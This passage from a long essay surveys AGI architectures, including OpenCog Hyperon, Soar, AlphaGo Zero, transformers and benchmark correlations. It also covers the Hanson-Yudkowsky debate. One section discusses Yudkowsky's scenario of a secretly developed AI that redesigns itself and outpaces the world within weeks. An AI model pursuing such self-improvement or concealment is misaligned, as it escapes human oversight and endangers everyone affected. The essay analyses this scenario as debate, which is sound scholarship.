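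OpenCog scaled poorly and was hard to use, so its developers rebuilt it almost from scratch as OpenCog Hyperon. The main addition is a programming language called MeTTa. Programs in MeTTa are part of the AtomSpace, so the system can inspect and rewrite them like any other knowledge. Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should avoid inventing languages, because some who did had spent thirty years on little else. He made an exception because his team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed.

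A promotional article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, credits Hyperon with supporting work in games, bioinformatics, mathematics and robotics by 2025, though a list of applications doesn't measure performance. The project's most visible product in 2026 is OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a large language model with the AtomSpace. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls it the first result of the Hyperon research that an average person can easily chat with. Its core is about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core*. The guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* describes how the language model directs two logic engines, one of which is PLN.

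PLN was one of several cooperating components in CogPrime, but in OmegaClaw it is a tool for a language model that the Hyperon team did not invent. If OmegaClaw performs well, the language model may be the main reason. An ablation could settle this by comparing the same model's performance on the same tasks with and without the AtomSpace and the logic engines. No well-known result of this kind exists, and Hyperon as a whole also lacks published scores on a widely used benchmark of general ability.

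Software may also do some of the assembly. Goertzel (2026), in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, reports that many people at that summer's AGI conference were asking groups of AI agents to combine published papers into an AGI program. He proposes a procedure called OmegaHive for testing such efforts and letting them build on one another, and his team is trying preliminary versions. This approach resembles Clune's advice to let a search process combine the building blocks, except that the agents start with blocks that people have already published.

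### Objections and replies

Nobody has shown that cognitive synergy produces general intelligence. Goertzel accepts this and regards his formal model as an early step. His positive case rests mainly on the analogy with the brain and on the fact that no single method has been enough. His theory predicts poor results until the parts are present and well adapted, so a disappointing system is only weak evidence against it. Researchers could still test the theory on a small scale by giving PLN and MOSES a set of problems separately and then together, with the same total computing time, and counting how many more they solve when they can share unfinished work.

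Hand-built knowledge is a more serious problem for Soar. Thórisson, who turned against hand-built architectures, would add that Soar can't reorganise its own structure. Soar's designers can reply that only the mechanisms are fixed, and that the system can acquire knowledge through chunking, rewards or instruction. But chunking alone mostly saves conclusions that Soar could already reach, so Soar still needs another source of knowledge.

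A language model is one possible source of knowledge for Soar. The agent in *CogRec* (2025) recommends products to users. When it reaches an impasse, it queries a language model and uses chunking to turn the answer into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* uses language models to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. Both methods reduce the work for people, but much of the knowledge then comes from a general trained network. An agent could also turn a wrong answer into a permanent rule.

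When Goertzel first studied AI, he also thought it absurd to hand-code everything a human mind needs to know. After trying to build self-organising systems, he understood why other researchers had settled for rules.

Neither project has shown that its system becomes steadily more capable with more computing power and data, as developers of language models have. Goertzel replies that OpenCog's old software could not scale but that Hyperon should be able to. He also denies that scaling language models will lead to full human-level AGI, a view he repeated in May 2026 in the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026).

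His point about software is plausible, but he has given similar explanations before. He wondered whether his programs of the early 1990s had failed for lack of scale, and he found the technology of the time inadequate for Webmind. These explanations may all be correct, in which case the design has not yet had a fair test in three decades of work.

### Can a law identify work on AGI?

OpenCog's mixture of narrow and general uses also led Goertzel and Pitt to argue in 2012 that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI development. They considered the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that human-level AGI might be near. They expected that after such a moment, countries would compete for the benefits and secret AGI work would be harder to detect than nuclear tests.

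Before that moment, a ban would need a rule that separates AGI research from ordinary AI. Goertzel and Pitt thought no rule could be clear enough, because modules such as OpenCog's belong to both. They asked how intelligent a search tool or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI but reached no definite conclusion. Governments would not avoid the problem by banning all AI, because their armies and economies use planning systems, search engines and trading programs.

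This is a good argument against a law that defines AGI research by its subject, but current laws use other criteria. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per adjustable number for each piece of text, so a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

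A regulator can apply these rules without deciding whether a model is a step towards AGI. The rules are not bans, so they don't settle Goertzel and Pitt's doubt that governments would stop development. But they show that a law can cover some of the most capable general systems without also covering house-cleaning robots and spam filters.

The rules work because general ability currently comes mostly from a few very large training runs. They would fail if an AGI consisted of many small parts, as the assembly claim predicts. Three hundred parts that each took 10²² calculations to train would need 3 × 10²⁴ in total, less than a third of the EU's threshold even if the regulator added them together. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but if Goertzel is right about synergy, the dangerous ability might not exist in any single model.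 In a system like OmegaClaw, the thresholds could cover the company that trained the language model but not the people who connected it to the other components.

More efficient training would cause a similar problem, since developers could reach the same ability with fewer calculations. Regulators could lower the thresholds, but if they lowered them far enough, the rules would cover many ordinary narrow programs, and lawmakers would again need the distinction that Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could draw.

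## AlphaGo Zero and the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, became stronger than its predecessors after its designers removed parts, whereas Watson had improved as its developers added them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and Yudkowsky soon cited it as evidence in a dispute with Hanson that had begun in 2008. They disagree about whether a better general design could let one AI project suddenly overtake all the others.

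### How the first AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo played well after examining a tiny fraction of them.

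AlphaGo had four main parts. The policy network estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move, so that the program could ignore most moves. It learned from almost 30 million positions in human games and predicted the human move 57% of the time. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. The rollout policy was a cruder move predictor, right only 24% of the time but about 1,500 times faster. AlphaGo used it for rollouts, which means playing a position out to the end of the game to see who won.

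The fourth part, a tree search, combined the other three. It explored one line of play at a time, choosing moves that had done well in earlier explorations or that the policy network favoured but the search had seldom tried. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, then updated its figures for every move that led there. After a few seconds, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most often.

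DeepMind also had a second policy network, which had improved by playing against earlier versions of itself and beat the first in more than 80% of games. Yet AlphaGo played better when its search used the first network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore. Clune's worry that a building block may work well with some components but not others applied even to a system this small.

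The team used ablation to measure how much each part contributed to the system's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. A player with a 200-point advantage wins about three games in four, and one with a 400-point advantage wins about ten in eleven.

| Version of AlphaGo on one machine | Elo | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | 2,890 | |
| **Without the value network** | 2,416 | 474 |
| **Without rollouts** | 2,177 | 713 |
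| **With a cruder predictor instead of the policy network** | 2,077 | 813 |
| **Policy network alone, without search** | 1,517 | 1,373 |

Every part of AlphaGo made a large difference to its performance, whereas removing any one scorer barely affected Watson's. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

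### AlphaGo Zero and its self-play loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Its input was the recent history of the stones on the board, without hand-made features such as whether a group could escape capture. A single network replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks and produced both kinds of estimate. The search relied on this network alone, without rollouts.

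Without human games, the program had to create its own training material.

1. The network starts with random settings, so its first games are close to random.
2. Before each move, the search runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network and counts how often it tries each move.
3. The program picks a move according to these counts and plays both sides until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's counts, and its forecast of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
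5. The updated network plays 400 games against the best earlier one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network proposes alone. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the positions after it look so good that the search tries it in 900 of the 1,600 simulations. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move from 10% towards 56%, its share of the simulations. The next search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations on harder questions.

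Training reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖², where z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of that result, π is the search's move probabilities and p is the network's. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. The last term discourages large positive or negative values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0, a result DeepMind (2017) put at the centre of its announcement. The program rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later abandoned some of them for new ones. It was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up almost at once.

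AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while the predecessor it defeated used 48. Training took far more computing power. The program played 4.9 million games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, the games add up to about 12 years of playing time, so about 1,500 must have been in progress at any moment.

### What each change was worth

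The AlphaGo Zero team also ran something close to the swap tests. It trained four network designs on the same set of games. Each design either separated or merged the policy and value networks, and used either the older type of network or a newer one, the residual network, in which information can skip layers. The team then combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search. The residual type added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600. A 600-point advantage means winning about 97% of games.

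The residual network was a better part, while merging the two networks changed the architecture even in the strict sense, so better parts and architectural change mattered about equally here. Merging is the reverse of assembly, and a single network doing both jobs outperformed two specialised ones. It was slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves but better at judging positions. Silver and colleagues attribute some of the gain to saved computation, and more of it to the network having to find one representation of the board that served both purposes. AlphaGo Zero did borrow one part, the residual network, from image recognition.

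Search, a simple program that people wrote by hand, remained indispensable to AlphaGo Zero. The largest measured gap was between the final network alone, with an Elo rating of 3,055, and the same network with search, at 5,185. The network alone was nearly as strong as the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui, but the Elo formula predicts that it would win only about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Nobody can measure such a ratio directly, and it understates what search contributed, because the network had learned its moves from search.

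The program AlphaGo Master helps separate the effect of the new design from the effect of dropping human knowledge. Master used the new learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts. The version that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739, Master had 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero had 5,185. The new design therefore added about 1,100 points while human knowledge was still in place, and removing that knowledge coincided with a further gain of about 330. Master and AlphaGo Zero also differed in their use of rollouts and may have trained for different lengths of time, so this is not a clean ablation, but most of the improvement came before DeepMind discarded the human games.

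### AlphaZero and MuZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's generalisation of the method, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and reached a superhuman level in each in less than a day. According to *truth from zero* (2017), AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, a chess program that people had refined for decades. Critics objected to the match conditions, but in a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

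In 2020, Stockfish's developers responded to the success of neural networks by adding a small one to judge positions, while keeping their fast search. The change made the engine much stronger. Henderson and Clark would call this a modular innovation, meaning a new kind of component in an old arrangement.

In 2019, DeepMind introduced MuZero, which went further by searching without being given the rules. It learned to predict the consequences of moves, but only those its search needed, and its networks were trained together end to end. It matched AlphaZero at board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

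The same method could therefore master many games, but each game needed its own training run. A copy of AlphaZero that had learned chess couldn't play shogi. Like DeepQA and Soar, AlphaZero was a general architecture that engineers could use to make narrow systems. It was much more convenient than DeepQA because they didn't have to write new components for each game.

### Content and architecture

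In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether an AI could go "foom", meaning that its abilities would quickly rise far above everyone else's. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson uses "content" to mean what a mind has accumulated, including its facts, skills, habits and methods for particular problems. Architecture is the general design that acquires and uses this content. A doctor and a lawyer, for example, have much the same architecture but different content. Hanson thinks that content accounts for most of what a mind can do, and that people and organisations build it up through many small innovations.

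Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "Intelligence is mostly about architecture". He saw intelligence as the ability to learn many things rather than a store of things already learned. He expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computation than a human. He also thought good architecture comes mostly from deep insights, which a small group might have.

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. After building Eurisko, a program that Yudkowsky admired for its design, Lenat concluded that AI learned slowly because it knew too little. He then started Cyc, an enormous database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson considered Cyc promising, while Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the world.

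Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Hanson summarized the arguments in *Debating Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as one would expect if some brains are better at thinking in general. Hanson replied that brain chemistry could explain this without any difference in architecture. Yudkowsky also cited the many known errors in human reasoning as a sign that better designs are possible. Hanson answered that a mind has to give up some accuracy to save time and resources, so some of these errors may be a reasonable tradeoff. He cited Watson as a system that succeeded by integrating many small contributions.

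In 2008, Hanson had already identified the main weakness of the argument from human flaws. Flaws in human minds suggest that better architectures exist, but they don't show how much those architectures would add compared with content, or how hard they are to find. Similarly, someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car. The audience's vote went from 45–40 in Yudkowsky's favour to 33–32 in Hanson's, though Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

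### Why a sudden lead depends on the answer

The relative importance of architecture and content matters because, Hanson argues, competitors differ more when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices. If an AI's ability comes from 1,000 equally useful small improvements, and each of two teams has an even chance of finding each one, the teams will have about 500 improvements each. The better team will typically lead by about 18, or less than 4%. If the ability depends instead on a single insight that each team has an even chance of finding, then half the time only one team will find it, and the other will have none of the ability.

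A lead could also grow in the scenario that Yudkowsky defended, where an AI with one powerful insight into thinking would find the next insight before any of its rivals, redesign itself and repeat the process. It might begin with almost no knowledge of the world and still out-learn everyone else within weeks. Yudkowsky thought the argument would hold even if the rise took two years. Hanson objected that the rest of the world might notice after one year and use the second to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

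Hanson's historical counterexample was the engineer Douglas Engelbart. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and was using its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart saw the potential of computers years before most people, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones. But people still did all the thinking when they used Engelbart's tools, so Engelbart's case is weak evidence about a tool that can do research itself.

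A sudden lead could happen without big architectural insights. A reader of Hanson's summary pointed out that the first AI to surpass the best human researchers might produce ten or a hundred times as many insights per week, each of them small. Its owner could then pull ahead even if Hanson were right about content. Rivals could catch up only by copying the AI's results or building an equally fast one.

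### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero fitted his expectations better than Hanson's. A simpler design had beaten a more complicated one and had discarded centuries of accumulated Go knowledge. One laboratory had gone far ahead of the field without buying components from a market of specialists. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to beating all of them, although no AI had redesigned itself.

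Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that perform some tasks at a superhuman level, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression (a standard way of fitting a line to data), and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot inside such a tool. But people solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of tools, and in those systems, he wrote, "architecture matters a lot less than does lots of complex detail". He thought the relevant contest was between one AI and the rest of the world, across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy, and that one more simple tool was little evidence of how that contest would go.

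Hanson's reply is fair about the scope of the evidence, but it understates AlphaGo Zero's significance. Earlier Go programs were themselves combinations of tools and hand-made detail, and the new design made much of that detail unnecessary. If this kept happening in increasingly broad systems, Hanson's distinction between simple tools and complex combinations would lose its force. One reader of his reply suggested that the evidence to look for is a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

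In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a "lump", an advance too large to fit a picture of steady progress shared by all teams. He added that computing had produced lumps of this size for 70 years. Researchers in the 1960s had also thought that a machine that could play good chess would be able to do almost anything.

Later developments in computer Go support both men. DeepMind's lead over other Go programs didn't last once it had published its method. In 2018 researchers at Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a public reimplementation that won all 20 of its games against top professionals. In 2019 David Wu presented KataGo, which used a collection of smaller improvements, some specific to Go, to reach comparable strength with about a fiftieth of the computation. One new design produced the jump, as Yudkowsky would expect, and much of the later progress came from details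 and shared knowledge, as Hanson would expect. We can't infer how long DeepMind would have stayed ahead if it had kept the method secret.

### From one game to general ability

AlphaGo Zero learned in unusually favourable conditions. It had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows each move. It could see the whole board, and every game ended with a clear winner. The team also built in the shape of the grid and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. Silver and colleagues state that their approach applies most directly to games like Go, in which nothing is hidden and one player's gain is the other's loss.

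Few tasks in the economy have these properties. A company that wants to learn how to launch products can't launch 4.9 million of them in three days, or go back and see what would have happened at a lower price. A person playing one game a day would need more than 13,000 years to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero did in its first run. MuZero didn't need a supplied simulator during search, but it still learned from about 20 billion frames of each Atari game, roughly ten years of continuous play.

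Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. But people needed centuries to develop knowledge that the program surpassed in days, starting from the same rules. He challenged Hanson's side to openly state its remaining assumption that the real world contains a lot of information that even a very fast learner could not absorb quickly. This was a reasonable demand. The assumption is plausible where experiments take time, as in drug trials, but much less plausible where people have already written the answers down.

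More complicated games gave mixed results. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating human players. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in the same year, learned from self-play without human games, but its developers had limited the choice of characters, scripted some decisions and designed intermediate rewards by hand.

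Even within Go, superhuman programs can have weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit the Go program KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It won by getting KataGo to misjudge large circular groups of stones, a strategy an amateur could learn. Nobody ran this attack on AlphaGo Zero, but KataGo uses much the same method. KataGo's high rating against ordinary opponents was a poor guide to how it would handle unfamiliar positions.

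Another reader of Hanson's reply suggested a middle position. General reasoning about the real world may require many different insights and techniques, yet still be a single research target. A team that combined them would get an AI that became competent at chemistry, engineering and programming at about the same time, since humans didn't evolve a separate module for each. The team might have few useful products to sell before then. On this view, a general AI could have many parts and still arrive suddenly, and the assembly claim would be partly wrong because the parts would not have begun as successful narrow products. Someone else asked for evidence that the brain works this way rather than through many fairly specialised subsystems, a question that neuroscience doesn't settle.

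### How the predictions have fared

In 2023 a detailed review of the published debate concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, although weighting the topics differently could give anything from a tie to a large lead for him. Yudkowsky had been right to dismiss Cyc and to expect that AI would probably arrive before computer simulations of scanned human brains. Hanson had thought the simulations marginally more likely to come first. Hanson had been right that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread easily between projects. He had also put more weight on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind as capable as a human's, but the main advances since 2012 have used rapidly growing amounts of computation.

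The reviewer reached no clear verdict on content or on the number of insights required. AlphaGo Zero supported Yudkowsky's position on content, but language models, which learn from vast quantities of human writing, supported Hanson's. Yudkowsky has argued that language models support his side because a fairly simple design turned out to work across many subjects, but the reviewer could not find that prediction stated clearly in the debate. Several readers disputed the scoring, some because they thought the important ideas behind language models were few and simple.

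Hanson and Yudkowsky are partly to blame for the disagreement over scores, because neither had said precisely what would count as a big insight or as content. The finding about computation is the most relevant to whether one project could suddenly take the lead. A project that needs a huge number of chips is harder to hide than one that needs only a good idea, and fewer rivals can afford to copy it.

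Yudkowsky's conclusion about the danger has not changed, but he now describes the technology differently. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares write that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them, and that they understand the training procedure but not the mind it produces. This description differs greatly from the deep insights into architecture that he expected in 2008, and it does not settle how much of a trained system's ability comes from its design and how much from the content it has absorbed.

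## Large language models: one network for many tasks

Large language models are the strongest counterexample to the assembly claim. One trained network can translate a letter, write a program, explain a contract and answer a chemistry question, and nobody built a separate module for any of these tasks. AlphaGo Zero had already replaced several hand-made parts with one network, but only for Go. Language models did the same for much of the work that people do with text. The trained network inside an AI product, without the software around it, is its base model. (Some researchers reserve this term for a network that has been through only the first stage of training.)

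### One block design, repeated

A language model estimates which token comes next in a text, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Nearly all current models use some version of the transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google presented in 2017. A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of blocks, and turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The blocks share one design, but each has its own weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 blocks and represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers.

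Each block has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. It scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. In "Nixon resigned, and Ford pardoned him", suppose the scores at "him" are 3 for "Nixon", 1 for "Ford" and 0 for "resigned", ignoring the other words. A token with score s gets a share proportional to eˢ, so "Nixon" gets 84%, "Ford" 11% and "resigned" 4%. The list for "him" then takes in mostly information about Nixon. Each block of GPT-3 does this 96 times in parallel, each with its own learned way of scoring.

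The feed-forward network then transforms each token's list separately. If each list has d numbers, attention uses about 4d² weights per block and the feed-forward network about 8d². For GPT-3, that makes 1.8 billion weights per block and 174 billion in all 96 blocks, out of a total of 175 billion.

Each block adds its results to a token's list of numbers instead of replacing the list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this list as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. OpenCog's AtomSpace is also a shared memory, but people designed its format, whereas training determines what the numbers in a transformer's lists mean.

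In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI ran something close to a swap test on this design. The arrangement of the transformer's blocks mattered very little. With the number of weights roughly fixed, a transformer with 6 wide blocks had a prediction error within 3% of one with 48 narrow blocks. The choice of a transformer mattered more. LSTMs, an older type of network that carries information along a text one step at a time, predicted about as well near the start of a passage but fell behind later in it.

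### The stages of training

In pre-training, the network predicts each next token in a collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts all the weights to make the actual token more probable. The error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave it. If p rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the error falls from 1.39 to 0.69. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and later models have used many trillions.

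After pre-training, a network continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. It may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. People also compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

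Reasoning models go through another stage of training. They write out long intermediate steps before answering problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and the training reinforces the steps that led to correct answers. The stages have different goals and data, but they generally adjust the same network rather than adding a separate reasoning module.

### From separate systems to shared weights

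Translation, programming tools and question answering used to be separate fields with separate systems. A typical translation program of the 2000s combined a table of matching phrases, a model for reordering them and a model for judging whether the result was fluent, none of which helped anyone write code.

A single network can learn all these tasks by predicting the next token because ordinary text contains examples of them. Completing "The French word for bread is" requires some French, and continuing a program after a comment describing what it should do requires programming ability. The tasks also overlap, since a fact about Nixon is equally useful in an English essay and a French one.

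About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, but it could translate between French and English when its prompt included a few sample translations. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 39.2 from French into English, compared with 35.0 for the best specialised system in its developers' comparison. From English into French, it scored 32.6, compared with 45.6 for the best specialised system. GPT-3 solved none of the 164 short programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Codex, a relative of GPT-3 with extra training on code, solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt. Two years later GPT-4, a general model, solved 67%.

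*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes the field as dominated by models intended to do everything. Some specialised language models remain, and the analysis mentions OpenAI's later Codex series and a code-completion model from the software company Cursor.

Language models inherited ideas from narrow AI. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for translation. Residual connections, which add each block's output to its input, came from image recognition, and a common method for splitting text into tokens began as a way to compress files. In these cases, developers reused a design or an algorithm and trained new models from scratch. If the assembly claim is right, AGI will reuse the narrow systems themselves, with their abilities already in place.

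### The bitter lesson and its limits

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known explanation for this kind of result in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation had eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first and then held progress back, while search and learning kept improving as computation became cheaper.

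Sutton thought the contents of minds were so complex that researchers should build only the methods for discovering them. This is compatible with Hanson's belief that most ability comes from accumulated content, but it is a reason not to have engineers assemble that content by hand.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere. Image networks, for example, learned so well partly because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Developers of language models likewise chose the transformer, the training text and the stages of training. The lesson applies to the long run, so it gives little guidance to a team with a deadline, such as IBM's before the *Jeopardy!* match. It is weakest where data are scarce, as in robotics, because extra computation can't supply the missing data.

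Sutton doubts that language models are the best example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview he objected that they learn from what people have written instead of from the consequences of their own actions, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

### A common factor in test scores

If language models have a general ability, a model that does well on one test should tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people in 1904 and proposed a common factor, g, to explain it. Researchers now apply similar statistics to AI, treating each model like a person who has taken several tests.

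One method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, this sum captures a share of the variation equal to (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K. With five tests, that share is 20% if the tests are unrelated and 77% if r is 0.71.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong common factor and a weaker one related to knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor was enough for its tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also examined how the pattern changed over time. Epoch AI used scores from the data for its capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks.

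| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ilić and Gignac** | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| ***A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*** | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| **Krakauer** | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |
| **Epoch AI** | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about half |

In people, the common factor typically explains 40–60%. The figures for models depend on which tests the researchers chose and how they treated missing scores. Epoch AI, for instance, filled the gaps with scores from similar models, which may have made the data look more uniform. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found three factors rather than one (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), though comprehension was moderately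 correlated with both others.

A product made of independent narrow parts would probably produce weaker correlations between test scores. If a company bought its translation program from one supplier and its coding program from another, a better coding program would not change the translation score. Scores would still correlate across products if rich companies bought the best version of everything, but scores on tests of similar skills should correlate far more strongly than scores on tests of different skills. In Epoch AI's table of benchmark correlations, the median is only slightly higher for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests (0.79), than for two in different categories (0.68).

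Scale and shared training data could produce much of this pattern. Newer models are usually larger and trained on more text of every kind, so they beat older ones on nearly any test. Krakauer tried to allow for this by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The common factor then explained 77% of the variation instead of 90%. Size alone seems to explain only part of the pattern, since a model's number of weights accounted for only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's common factor. But neither calculation removes the effect of shared data. Most developers train on overlapping collections of web text, and they all know which tests their customers will look at.

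The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a deeper difficulty against Spearman in 1916. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities of equal importance, and every test draws on a random 800 of them. Any two tests will share about 640 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 640 ÷ 800, or 0.8. A strong common factor would appear even though no single general ability exists. The correlations are therefore evidence against separate parts that each serve one subject, but they are compatible with a very large number of small parts that many subjects share.

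After removing the common factor, Epoch AI found a modest second pattern, of borderline statistical significance, in which models did well at operating computers and office tasks but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that fitted it best all belonged to Anthropic's Claude family, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar work, which apparently did not make its models equally exceptional at mathematics.

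Krakauer found that two science and mathematics tests were still correlated after he removed the common factor, as were tests of school arithmetic and programming. He interprets this as specialisation beneath the general factor. The average remaining correlation of −0.24 does not support this interpretation, because removing a factor that affects five tests equally always makes the average about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25. He also found that the common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among newer models. The 64% figure comes from only four models, and he describes such results as provisional.

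Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, and the abilities improve together because customers want all of them. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. If the contingent explanation is right, progress towards AGI could require hundreds of specialised efforts, much as the assembly claim suggests. But developers would be assembling training data rather than software components, and the abilities would still share one network.

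### Experts that don't divide by subject

Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sounds like an assembly of specialists. Each block has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the router gives each expert a score and converts the scores into shares, as attention does. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their shares are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If the router selects two experts, the model runs only the first two and adds their outputs, weighted by 0.64 and 0.24. Because such models use only about 2–15% of their weights for any token, developers can make them much larger without a matching increase in the computation needed for each answer.

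Researchers have not found separate experts for subjects such as medicine and law in mixture-of-experts models, although the name suggests them. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which introduced an early open model of this type, reports no obvious division by topic, apart from a slight difference for mathematics. The router responded more to syntax than to topic. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in the later layers of another model mostly perform small operations, such as closing a bracket in a mathematical formula.

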